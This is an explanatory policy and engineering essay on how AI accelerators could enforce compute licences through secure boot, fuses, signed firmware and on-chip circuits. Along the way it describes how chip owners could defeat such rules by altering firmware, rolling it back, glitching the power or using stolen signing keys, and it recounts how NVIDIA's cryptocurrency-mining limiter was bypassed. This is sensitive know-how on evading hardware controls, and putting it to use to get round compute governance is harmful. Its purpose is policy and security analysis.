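# Secure boot and firmware integrity in AI chips that enforce compute rules

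## What is a compute rule that a chip enforces on itself?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. A data-center graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, does thousands of these operations at once. The policy debate often refers to data-center GPUs from NVIDIA, the largest maker, by the names of their generations: Hopper, then Blackwell, then Vera Rubin.

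An on-chip rule is a limit on how an AI chip can be used. The chip itself checks and enforces the limit, without contacting anyone outside at that moment. The simplest example is a licence with an end date. The chip works normally while it holds a valid licence, and slows down or stops when the licence expires.

A compute rule that a chip enforces on itself is usually written into firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and runs on its internal controllers. In a GPU, these controllers are small processors that bring up the memory at power-on, set clock speeds and power limits, hand out work and report the chip's condition. The rule could also go in the driver, the program above the firmware through which the server's operating system uses the GPU. But the chip's owner administers the server and can replace the driver or the whole operating system within hours, removing any limit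 written there. Firmware is harder for the owner to change because the manufacturer writes it, and a modern AI chip checks that the manufacturer approved it before running it.

Governments want rules of this kind because their present controls act mostly at the point of sale. The United States, for example, decides which chips companies may ship to which countries, and it still allows NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, into China case by case. After the sale, a middleman can resell the chip, or rent out time on it over the internet to a customer in a country where the chip itself may not go. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that such controls work badly alone, because smugglers were already moving AI chips and controls broad enough to stop them would hurt American firms and put off friendly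 buyers. More recently, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China. CNAS argued that rules on the chip would let governments aim their controls at particular users and uses, and later use the same mechanisms to check international agreements on very large training runs.

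The older approach is usage reporting, in which an operator tells someone what it ran. For example, an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required AI developers to report training runs above a set number of operations, and American cloud companies to report such runs by foreign customers. Such reports can be trusted only as far as the operator is honest or an auditor can check them. CNAS proposes strengthening them with what it calls verification. The user makes a claim about a training run, such as how much computation it used, and a protected area of the chip (a "trusted execution environment") backs the claim in a form that an outsider can check without seeing the user's data. Someone still has to act if the claim fails the check.

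The chip itself enforces an on-chip rule. CNAS, a think tank, favours an operating licence, in which a security module on the chip lets it run only while it holds a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. An owner who bought the chip in breach of an export agreement, or who refuses a legally required check, gets no renewal. RAND, another think tank, has proposed an offline licence that caps how much processing a chip may do before its owner must renew. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes and criticises this idea. Rules like these can work in a building that no inspector may enter, but they depend on the chip behaving as its designers intended for years in somebody else's hands.

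CNAS, which advocates the idea, thought a working system would take a moderate amount of further work because AI chips already had some of the parts. It estimated that the leading firms would need 18 months to four years, with most of the work going into physical security. No US law yet requires such a module.

### Hashes, signatures and fuses

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes data of any length, such as a firmware image of several megabytes, and returns a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to control which ones. Finding a different file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts. A trillion machines each trying a trillion files a second would need about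 10^35 times the age of the universe. A chip that already holds the correct hash can therefore detect altered firmware by hashing what it receives and comparing the two hashes.

A stored hash recognises only one file, though, and manufacturers revise firmware often. Digital signatures solve this problem. The manufacturer generates two matching keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the signing key secret and stores the verification key on its chips. To approve a new firmware image, the manufacturer hashes it, uses the signing key to compute a signature from the hash, and ships the signature with the firmware. The chip hashes the image again and uses the verification key to check that the matching signing key produced that signature for that hash. The verification key does not need to be secret, because it can check signatures but cannot make them. Licences can work the same way. A regulator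 could sign a message meaning "this chip, with this serial number, may run until 31 March", and the chip could check it without a network connection.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the signing key approved the firmware. It is no evidence that the firmware is free of mistakes.

The chip also needs to store the verification key where its owner cannot rewrite it. Otherwise the owner could generate a new pair of keys, swap in the new verification key and sign their own firmware. Chip makers use fuses for this. A fuse is a bit on the chip that can be written once and never reset; in many designs it is a tiny link that a pulse of current permanently alters. Designers often store only a hash of the verification key in fuses, since a 256-bit hash takes less room than some keys. The full key then comes with the firmware, and the chip hashes it and checks that the result matches the stored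 hash.

Fuses also hold a chip's identity and its version counters. For example, a chip might set aside 16 fuses for counting, and each update that closes a serious security hole burns one more. The count can only go up, and the chip can refuse any firmware whose version number is below it. Without this rollback protection, an owner could load last year's firmware, which still has a valid signature, and exploit a hole that the manufacturer has since closed.

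### When the owner is the adversary

Locks like these mostly protect a machine's owner from other people. Google, one of CNAS's examples, uses on-chip features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. A lock that enforces a compute rule instead has to stop the person who holds the chip from breaking the rule. That person can keep the chip on a bench for a year, buy laboratory equipment, and ruin a few chips while learning how to defeat the lock. An owner with thousands of chips can easily spare a few.

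Some devices already restrict what their own users can do. CNAS mentions the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised apps, and multiplayer games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But a laboratory that needs more computing power than the law allows may have a government's backing, and so far more resources than someone cheating at a game. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these features do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

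How strong the protection must be depends on the chip's owner. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which differ roughly in how much the owner minds getting caught. In security engineering, an adversary is anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation.

A minimally adversarial owner has little to gain and much to lose from breaking the rule. An example is a big cloud company in an allied country that is audited and publicly traded. It might delay an inconvenient update, interpret the licence terms loosely, or let an engineer apply a workaround posted online, but it is unlikely to take a chip apart. The security features already on commercial chips, together with contracts, are probably enough for this kind of owner.

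A covertly adversarial owner wants to get rid of the rule without anyone finding out. It could be a firm that signed an export agreement to get its chips, or a state that plans to cheat on a treaty it has joined. Such an owner would look for methods that leave no trace, such as exploiting an undisclosed firmware flaw, using a stolen signing key, faking location data, or altering a few hundred chips and showing inspectors only the rest. CNAS emphasizes making chips tamper-evident, so that an attempt to open one leaves permanent traces. It judges that this could suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally.

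An openly adversarial owner does not care whether its tampering is detected. It may have smuggled the chips in, or the government may have left the agreement and refused inspectors. This owner can try everything a covert one can, and can also grind open the package, probe the circuits, or jolt the power supply at the right instant so that the chip skips a check (glitching). It can hire specialists openly and share the method with others. Seals that only reveal tampering won't stop this owner, so the chip has to disable itself when someone opens it (a tamper-responsive design), or the attack has to cost more than the unlocked chips are worth. CNAS wanted government testing and a public prize for finding flaws before anyone relied on these mechanisms in harder settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

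Owners can move from one category to another. A customer who buys chips legally and behaves well may become openly adversarial after a diplomatic break, while still holding the same chips. The manufacturer can send out new firmware, if the owner is willing to install it, but it cannot add a stronger enclosure to hardware it no longer holds.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Congress is close to passing, would require much less than an on-chip rule. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export, so that someone can tell whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country. The Senate bill as first introduced defined the term in one broad phrase that covered software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a draft by the Michigan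 congressman dated 28 June and evidently meant for the House defence bill, kept the phrase and added examples. These include periodic on-site audits or inventories, location checks in which a trusted server at a known place pings the chip, and periodic "attestations" by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. Such attestations are statements by people, whereas engineers use the word for a signed report from the chip itself. Anything else that Commerce finds convincing also counts. Depending on what Commerce chose, an auditor with a list of serial numbers could satisfy the Act. A clause in the draft specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location check that needs new hardware. The draft would also give Commerce two years to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale.

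The Act is part of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed in some form every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it with two other chip bills when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal, who expected the combined text within days. The wording may differ from the June draft, since earlier versions have changed considerably. The May 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, while the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave it a year, as Rehman (2026) noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June draft kept the one-year deadline but said only that Commerce "may" make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, which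 the March version had required it to do. Beijing objects to the whole package, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, and the American chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements untested.

NVIDIA has started to impose tracking by contract. Faisal reported that on 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPUs, must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A year earlier, NVIDIA had presented the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and had said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to sites,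 and described the new requirement as "hardware-level location tracking".

That description is misleading, because Fleet Intelligence is software. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the finished service, the operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent reads temperatures, power draw, errors and configuration, sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service, and changes nothing on the machine. NVIDIA's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, describes how an administrator installs the agent with the usual commands for a Linux package.

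One of the agent's functions does check the chip itself. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the agent can request measurements of the chip's state, which the GPU signs with credentials that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust, the part of the system that everyone has to assume behaves correctly. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with reference values from its own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. This is attestation in the strict sense, and it would be much harder to fake than a temperature reading. The agent also runs on Hopper chips, but without attestation.

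However, the GPU does not need the agent to run, so an operator with administrator rights can switch the agent off and keep computing. NVIDIA would notice that the agent had stopped reporting and could send an inspector or refuse further sales. The arrangement is therefore still usage reporting, though it provides better evidence than a signed form.

A proposal closer to an on-chip rule may come in 2027. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the plan. It also reports Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives, discussing tracking in private, said "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has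 not yet introduced the bill, and its text will determine whether the chip itself or a server elsewhere would check the licence.

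## Does every such rule depend on the chip refusing modified firmware?

CNAS and RAND had described the offline licence only in outline, which made it harder to judge. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, specified what the chip does at each moment in the simplest version that might run on chips already in use. This version would reach the chips as a firmware update. Petrie's rough guess was three months for a proof of concept and six for something sturdier, with deployment possible within a year. A version built into new hardware would take two to four years.

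### A licence measured in clock cycles

In this design a licence is a small file with three fields. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the licence. The licence ID is a serial number that lets the chip tell a new licence from one it has already used. The third field is an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The regulator signs the file with its signing key.

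Petrie picked clock cycles over finer measures, such as the number of multiplications, because the aim is only to switch a chip on or off. All AI chips can count cycles, and a chip with several clocks could compare them to detect tampering.

Once secure boot has finished, the firmware does the following:

1. At start-up, and whenever the current allowance runs out, it looks in the chip's permanent memory for a usable licence. The device ID must match the chip, the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible number (a negative one fails), and the signature must match the regulator's verification key.
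2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a licence and does no computation until it gets one.
3. If a licence passes, the firmware records its ID as used and adds its cycles to a meter. The chip then works normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The firmware records the licence as used before the chip does any work. If it waited until the allowance ran out, an owner could cut the power just before that moment and use the same licence again. As a result, a chip loses whatever remains on its licence each time it powers down.

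The record of used licences also has to be stored where the owner cannot rewrite it. Chips already use fuses to count firmware versions, and Petrie suggests using spare ones for this record, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. A chip that burned one of 100 spare fuses for each licence could accept 100 licences, or one every 18 days over five years. Every unplanned power cut would waste a licence.

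The design stores the regulator's verification key in the firmware. The manufacturer's signature covers the whole firmware image, so if an owner changes the key, the signature becomes invalid and secure boot rejects the image. This needs no new hardware, but the licence check can be trusted only if the rest of the firmware can be.

### What happens if altered firmware can load

Suppose the chip would run any firmware the owner gave it. The owner could then defeat the scheme at any of its four steps.

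The neatest change is to replace the regulator's verification key with one from a key pair that the owner generates. The owner can then sign licences at will. The chip still compares device IDs, rejects reused licences and counts its cycles, but it now enforces the owner's licences instead of the regulator's.

Cruder changes work just as well. The owner can delete the refusal in step 2, so that a chip without a licence keeps running. They can remove the record in step 3, so that one genuine licence lasts forever. In step 4, they can stop the meter from counting down, or let it reach zero and delete the halt. The circuit that counts cycles may still be accurate, but no code acts on its total.

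Any one of these edits is enough, and each might change only a handful of instructions. Finding the right instructions is harder, because chip makers do not generally publish their firmware's source code, but someone has to do it only once for each firmware version. The same altered file then works on every chip of the model that will load it.

Attestation would not make the rule enforceable either. If the part of the chip that signs the report were still intact, the regulator could see from the report that the chip had loaded unfamiliar firmware and refuse to issue more licences, but the altered firmware would no longer need them.

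### The argument in general form

Little of this depends on the details of Petrie's design. For any rule written in firmware:

1. The rule takes effect only when particular instructions run on the chip's controllers, such as the ones that check a licence, read a meter or halt the chip.
2. Firmware that lacks those instructions, and is otherwise the same, leaves the chip able to compute at full speed.
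3. The owner controls the server and can get at the memory that stores the firmware, and so can offer the chip any firmware file.
4. Only the chip's own signature check keeps its controllers from running the owner's file.

A firmware rule binds an unwilling owner only as long as the chip refuses firmware the manufacturer has not approved.

Security engineers apply the same reasoning to protections unrelated to licences. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in a draft on data-center security that the physical platform is the first layer, and that its protections help ensure that higher-level controls can be trusted. *BARE-AI* (2026), a hardware proposal, uses performance monitors built into the chip to catch attackers who corrupt an AI model by flipping bits in memory. The paper acknowledges that if someone exploits the secure boot chain and takes over the trusted firmware, the monitors'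 settings are exposed and the only protection left is whatever the underlying platform provides.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of such proposals, calls licensing "closely related to Secure Boot". Secure boot is an extreme form of licensing, since a chip that finds inauthentic firmware does not start. The survey, following RAND, divides any licensing scheme into three parts: the licences, the meter that tracks use, and the throttling action that slows or stops the chip. A scheme fails if altered firmware can defeat any one of these parts. A design that does not rely on the chip refusing modified firmware must therefore put the licence check, the meter and the throttle all out of the firmware's reach.

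A mechanism that uses hardware can still depend on firmware. NVIDIA's H100 already has hardware counters that track arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, and RAND suggested adapting them for licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared this approach with other designs for on-chip metering and judged it the cheapest but also the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

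### Limits fixed in metal or fuses

A chip maker can limit a chip by leaving out some of the arithmetic units or some of the links that join chips into a cluster. A limit like this does not depend on secure boot, because firmware cannot add circuits that the chip lacks.

A limit set by fuses may or may not depend on secure boot. A maker can produce one design and blow fuses in some units to disable part of the chip. If the fuse directly controls the circuit that switches that part on, altered firmware cannot re-enable it, and the owner would have to repair the silicon. If the firmware instead reads the fuse at start-up and switches the part off, altered firmware can ignore the fuse, so the limit depends on secure boot. A buyer would have trouble telling from the outside which design a chip uses.

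Unlike a licence, limits built into a chip's metal cannot expire, be renewed or apply to one customer and not another. They suit export rules that cap the performance of every chip sold to a country, but they don't help a regulator who wants a full-speed chip to stop working if its owner breaks an agreement.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits that are built into the circuit but can still change while the chip runs. The design restricts the chip's access to its own fast memory, for example by shrinking or slowing the cache that its processing cores share. In simulations of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-center GPU, cutting one of these resources to an eighth slowed some AI workloads by up to 80%. The added circuitry was tiny. The controls have no interface visible to software, so altered firmware could not reach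 them. The design assumes that an adversary may have the chip in hand but that nobody can alter the on-chip hardware.

The throttle also needs a trigger to determine when the chip should slow down. Ma and colleagues leave that decision to other mechanisms, but require the path from the trigger to the throttle to be as well protected as the throttle itself. If the signal comes from outside, the chip must check its signature. If ordinary firmware does that check, the rule depends on secure boot again.

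The paper mainly addresses the risk of an AI model misbehaving on an honest operator's servers. A dishonest owner could more easily evade the rule by blocking the signal, and the paper acknowledges that adversaries may try this. A chip that runs at full speed until it receives a valid order to slow down will keep doing so in a building with no outside connection.

### Licence checks wired into the circuit

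*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that avoids that problem by disabling the chip by default. The chip has thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which performs a minor but essential operation, such as routing data. Each block works only while it has a current licence, and its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so blocking the regulator's messages stops the chip.

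The regulator's verification key is built into the circuit's physical layout, in permanent memory called mask ROM. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which it then counts down. An old licence can't be reused because the next random number will be different. Firmware might collect the random numbers and hand back the licences, but Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted. Altered firmware could fail to deliver these messages, but that would only shut the chip down.

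In this design, the licence check, the meter and the throttle are in hardware circuits instead of firmware, so they don't depend on secure boot, provided that no firmware setting can switch the circuits off. Petrie moves them partly because firmware designs could be vulnerable to physical attacks on single points of failure. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits, find a way to compute that avoids all of them, or steal the regulator's key.

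A manufacturer can fix a faulty licence check in firmware with an update, but can't fix one built into the circuit. A hardwired key is also permanent, so Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit what one stolen key would unlock.

The blocks are also some way from being ready. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Chips already in data centers would have to do without them.

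### A second processor that watches the first

The third candidate adds a small computer beside the accelerator and leaves the accelerator itself mostly unchanged. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this computer a guarantee processor. It monitors the accelerator's work, checks it against a set of rules, and can control whether the accelerator runs. In the most ambitious version, all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, so it can treat the accelerator as a black box. An owner who altered the accelerator's firmware would then gain much less, because that firmware would no longer enforce the rule.

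However, the guarantee processor runs its own code, and Petrie and Aarne want that code to be replaceable because both AI and the rules about it will change. The processor must therefore accept only updates signed by the right parties. Petrie and Aarne list secure boot with rollback protection among its requirements. The argument above also applies here, because an owner who could load altered code onto the guarantee processor could make it approve everything.

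So the rule depends on the guarantee processor's firmware instead of the accelerator's. That can still be an improvement, because an accelerator is a huge proprietary chip designed for speed, whereas the guarantee processor can be small, and its designers can publish its plans for outsiders to audit. It can also require signatures from several parties, such as a majority of the governments in an agreement, before it accepts new code. However, the owner may disconnect the guarantee processor, a risk that doesn't arise when the rule runs on the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne therefore put both processors inside a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure.

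The security module that CNAS favours belongs with this design, since it would check the chip's firmware, as secure boot does, as well as its operating licence. Both checks would therefore depend on the integrity of one hardened component. CNAS also suggested a firmware-only licence as a short-term measure for exports to places where smuggling is likely. That version depends on the accelerator's own secure boot.

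### What secure boot does not stop

A rule in firmware therefore needs secure boot, but secure boot is far from sufficient. Petrie's 2024 paper lists the ways an owner might attack the licensing scheme, and most of them leave the firmware untouched. The table below splits two of the paper's eight headings because each covers two different attacks.

| Attack | Does secure boot stop it? | What else the chip or regulator needs |
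|---|---|---|
| Load firmware with the licence check removed | Yes | Nothing, while the signature check holds |
| Load older signed firmware that never had the licence check | No, its signature is valid | Rollback protection |
| Use one licence many times | No | A record of used licences that the owner cannot rewrite |
| Use one licence on many chips | No | A device ID that the owner cannot change |
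| Tamper with the meter, for example at its signal wires | No | Several meters, with a penalty if they disagree |
| Run work in a way that avoids the usage check | No | A check tied to operations that all work requires |
| Disable the halt | Partly: it stops edits to the firmware, but not to circuits | Depends on how the chip halts |
| Forge licences with the regulator's stolen key | No | Several regulators signing each licence |
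| Sign altered firmware with the manufacturer's stolen key, or through an insider | No, the chip accepts it as genuine | Strict control of the key and of staff |
| Save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them | No | Proof that old licences are spent before new ones go out |

Petrie ranks firmware verification with rollback protection and permanent memory that is hard for an attacker to modify as the most important hardware features, ahead of attestation, redundant meters and protection against physical tampering. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot with rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip also has the protected memory, since it must store the minimum firmware version somewhere. That inference is reasonable, though nobody outside NVIDIA knows how much of the memory is free for recording licences. The 2025 survey lists how suitable existing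 secure boot technology is for protecting licences as an open research question.

Even owners with modest means have ways to evade the rules that secure boot does not prevent. Ansari expects commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting to rely mostly on three methods: modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, exploiting flaws in the approved code that validates licences, and rearranging workloads so that an automatic classifier does not recognise them. Properly enforced secure boot prevents the first method but not the other two.

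### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Between 2021 and 2022 NVIDIA ran something close to a public trial of a compute rule on its own GPUs. Cryptocurrency miners were buying its GeForce gaming cards to mine Ethereum. Mining consists of computing hashes, and a card's hash rate, the number it computes per second, determines what it earns. On 18 February 2021, NVIDIA's post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed, because its driver would detect characteristics of the mining algorithm and slow it down. The post also introduced a separate line of NVIDIA processors for professional miners. NVIDIA later called the limited cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR.

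The RTX 3060's mining limit was implemented mainly in the driver, which owners can normally replace. But NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said there was also "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the scheme relied on signature checks of the driver and the BIOS, so owners could not simply edit the limit out.

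The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and within three weeks NVIDIA had lifted its mining limit by mistake. NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme, and by 15 March two German hardware sites had confirmed that the card could mine at full speed with it. NVIDIA admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations, and withdrew it. By then other people had uploaded copies, and the driver had no expiry date. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, so nobody had to break a signature check.

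The episode does not prove that the limiter was purely driver-based or that the talk of a handshake was empty, as TechPowerUp (2021) concluded at the time. A working handshake that checks whether the driver comes from NVIDIA would have accepted this driver.

Notebookcheck reported that the driver kept the limiter off only if the card was the computer's primary card and had a display attached. On other cards the limiter came back after a few minutes. The driver was also for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around five dollars a day, which made the workaround worthwhile for a small miner.

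NVIDIA extended a revised limiter to other GeForce cards in May 2021, and this time outsiders found a way around it. NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered 70% of the cards' mining performance in August 2021 (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). It announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022 (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). The unlock covered every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. On 19 May NiceHash released software that recovered 90% of the mining performance of those cards as well (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022).

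Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that the new release required NVIDIA's driver version 512.15 or higher. That suggests miners kept NVIDIA's signed driver in place and ran NiceHash's program on top of it. NiceHash gave few details of its method, so the exact flaw is unclear, but an attack of this sort falls under Petrie's category of usage checks that the owner avoids, and stricter checks on the driver's signature would not have stopped it.

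NVIDIA responded with driver 512.95, which restored the limiter. But Murtaza (2022) pointed out on 27 May, in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, that owners could keep mining at full speed by staying on the old drivers. NVIDIA apparently dropped the limit altogether that October. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that a card with driver 522.25 was mining at twice its previous speed, though the release notes did not mention any change. Ethereum had stopped using mining the month before, so the limiter had already lost most of its purpose.

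This may not all carry over to a licence on an AI chip. The limiter had to distinguish mining from a graphics card's other work, so miners could try to disguise their mining. A licence that counts clock cycles applies to every workload alike, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build. The miners also faced a driver on their own computers, which is easier to study and replace than firmware inside a chip.

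An accident like the one with driver 470.05 could also happen with licensed chips. Engineers who develop such a chip need firmware that runs without a licence, at least for testing. If a copy signed with the production key were released, it would unlock every chip that accepts it. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by signing internal versions with a separate key that only its own test chips accept.

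## How does an AI chip decide which firmware it will run?

A chip that refuses unapproved firmware must begin with some code that nothing checks. That code checks the second piece of firmware before running it, the second piece checks the third, and so on until the whole chip is working. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust.

### One link in the chain

The chain starts in the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. When the power comes on, the circuitry makes one of the chip's controllers start there. The boot ROM then does roughly the following:

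1. It finds the next piece of firmware. The file usually sits in a flash memory chip on the circuit board or in the server's main memory, and the owner can rewrite both.
2. It copies the file into protected memory inside the chip, where nothing outside the controller can change it.
3. It checks the verification key. If the key came with the firmware, the ROM hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the chip's fuses. Some designs keep the whole key in the ROM instead.
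4. It hashes the firmware and uses the key to check that the signature matches that hash.
5. It checks that the version number is not below the minimum in the fuses, which provides rollback protection.
6. If every check passes, the controller jumps to the first instruction of the new firmware. If one fails, the controller stops or waits for another file.

The new firmware then verifies the next file the same way. Its code can include the verification key for that file, because the firmware's own signature already covers that code. Only the first key must be stored in the ROM or the fuses.

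A ROM's contents are identical on every chip of a model, but a manufacturer can burn fuses later and use a different key for each customer. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the start-up firmware of PCs and servers, stores its key in fuses. According to *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the manufacturer burns in the key at the factory and nobody can switch the check off afterwards.

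The copy in step 2 has to come before the signature check in step 4. If the boot ROM checked the firmware in the server's memory and then ran it from there, an owner could swap in an altered file after the check but before the firmware ran. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Copying first means the controller runs the same bytes it checked, provided that nothing else can write to the protected memory.

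### Why the first code can never change

Nothing checks the boot ROM, so its code must be unchangeable. An owner who could rewrite it could delete the signature check and load any firmware, making every later check worthless. Adding a second component to check the ROM only moves the problem, because that component also has to start from some code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which describes the small controllers inside NVIDIA's GPUs, therefore treats code hardwired into read-only memory as a requirement for a root of trust.

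The drawback is that mistakes in the boot ROM are permanent too. The boot ROM has to read a file that an attacker may have written, work out its length, copy it and do cryptography on it, and programmers make errors in all of these tasks. The manufacturer can fix an error in the next production run, but the chips it has already sold will keep it. New firmware doesn't help, because the faulty code runs before any firmware. Since every chip of the model has the same ROM, one error can lead to a class-wide break, an attack that works on all of them without anyone repeating the difficult work of developing it.

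Designers keep the boot ROM small and have it hand over early to a stage that the manufacturer can update, often called the first mutable code.

### A GPU that skips the check

Some GPUs run their firmware without checking it. Arm's Mali GPUs, which mostly go into phones and small computers, contain a microcontroller that schedules work and allocates resources. The driver on the main processor loads its firmware from an ordinary file. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of changing that firmware.

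They first made the firmware write a marker value to ordinary memory when the microcontroller reset. The value appeared, so nothing had verified the firmware. Next they made it write to memory belonging to a trusted execution environment, which should have been off limits, and that worked too. Finally they made their code run whenever a program submitted a task to the GPU, so it could wait for the system to decrypt the protected data and then read it.

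The attack requires control of the operating system's kernel. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a fix for the flaw, reports that an attacker with that control could copy protected data at over 40 megabytes a second or alter an AI model's answers unnoticed. An outside hacker would first have to gain this control, but the machine's owner already has it. If a licence check ran on a controller like this one, the owner could delete the check by replacing a file.

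Hasan proposes having the most privileged software on the main processor check the firmware's signature and version, load it, and lock the memory so that the driver cannot change it afterwards. The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average in an emulation, but Hasan did not test it on a real GPU. The proposal assumes that the privileged software is intact and that the attacker cannot touch the hardware. An owner trying to escape a compute rule also has physical possession of the main processor, so that processor would need its own chain of trust, starting from its boot ROM.

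Controllers in the GPUs that matter most for compute rules check the firmware they load, though Hasan writes as if GPU controllers in general do not. Lu and colleagues list firmware verification among the jobs of NVIDIA's security controller and note that AMD does not allow modified firmware on the controller that schedules its GPUs' work.

### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs also receive their main firmware from the driver, which the owner controls. The difference is that the GPU checks it.

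Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out the start-up sequence of the H100, a Hopper GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA has published only outlines of it, so they studied the open-source parts of its driver, intercepted the messages between driver and GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs for programmers writing a new open driver.

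On some systems, firmware authentication starts outside the GPU. A separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, authenticates the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM authenticates the same firmware again, so systems without the separate chip still have a check in the GPU's hardware.

The FSP starts as soon as the GPU gets power, without waiting for the server's processor. By the time the server loads the GPU driver, the FSP has finished its own secure boot and is waiting for instructions. The driver's next job is to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that initialises the GPU and manages its resources. The GSP needs two pieces of firmware: a loader, which is the GSP's first mutable code, and a main program called GSP-RM, short for resource manager. Both normally come with the driver, so NVIDIA can update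 them with each driver release. The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The driver places the loader and GSP-RM in the server's main memory, which has no protection against the owner.
2. The driver sends the FSP one message. It contains the loader's address, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3072 public key, an RSA-3072 signature, and some settings for the GSP.
3. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the loader.
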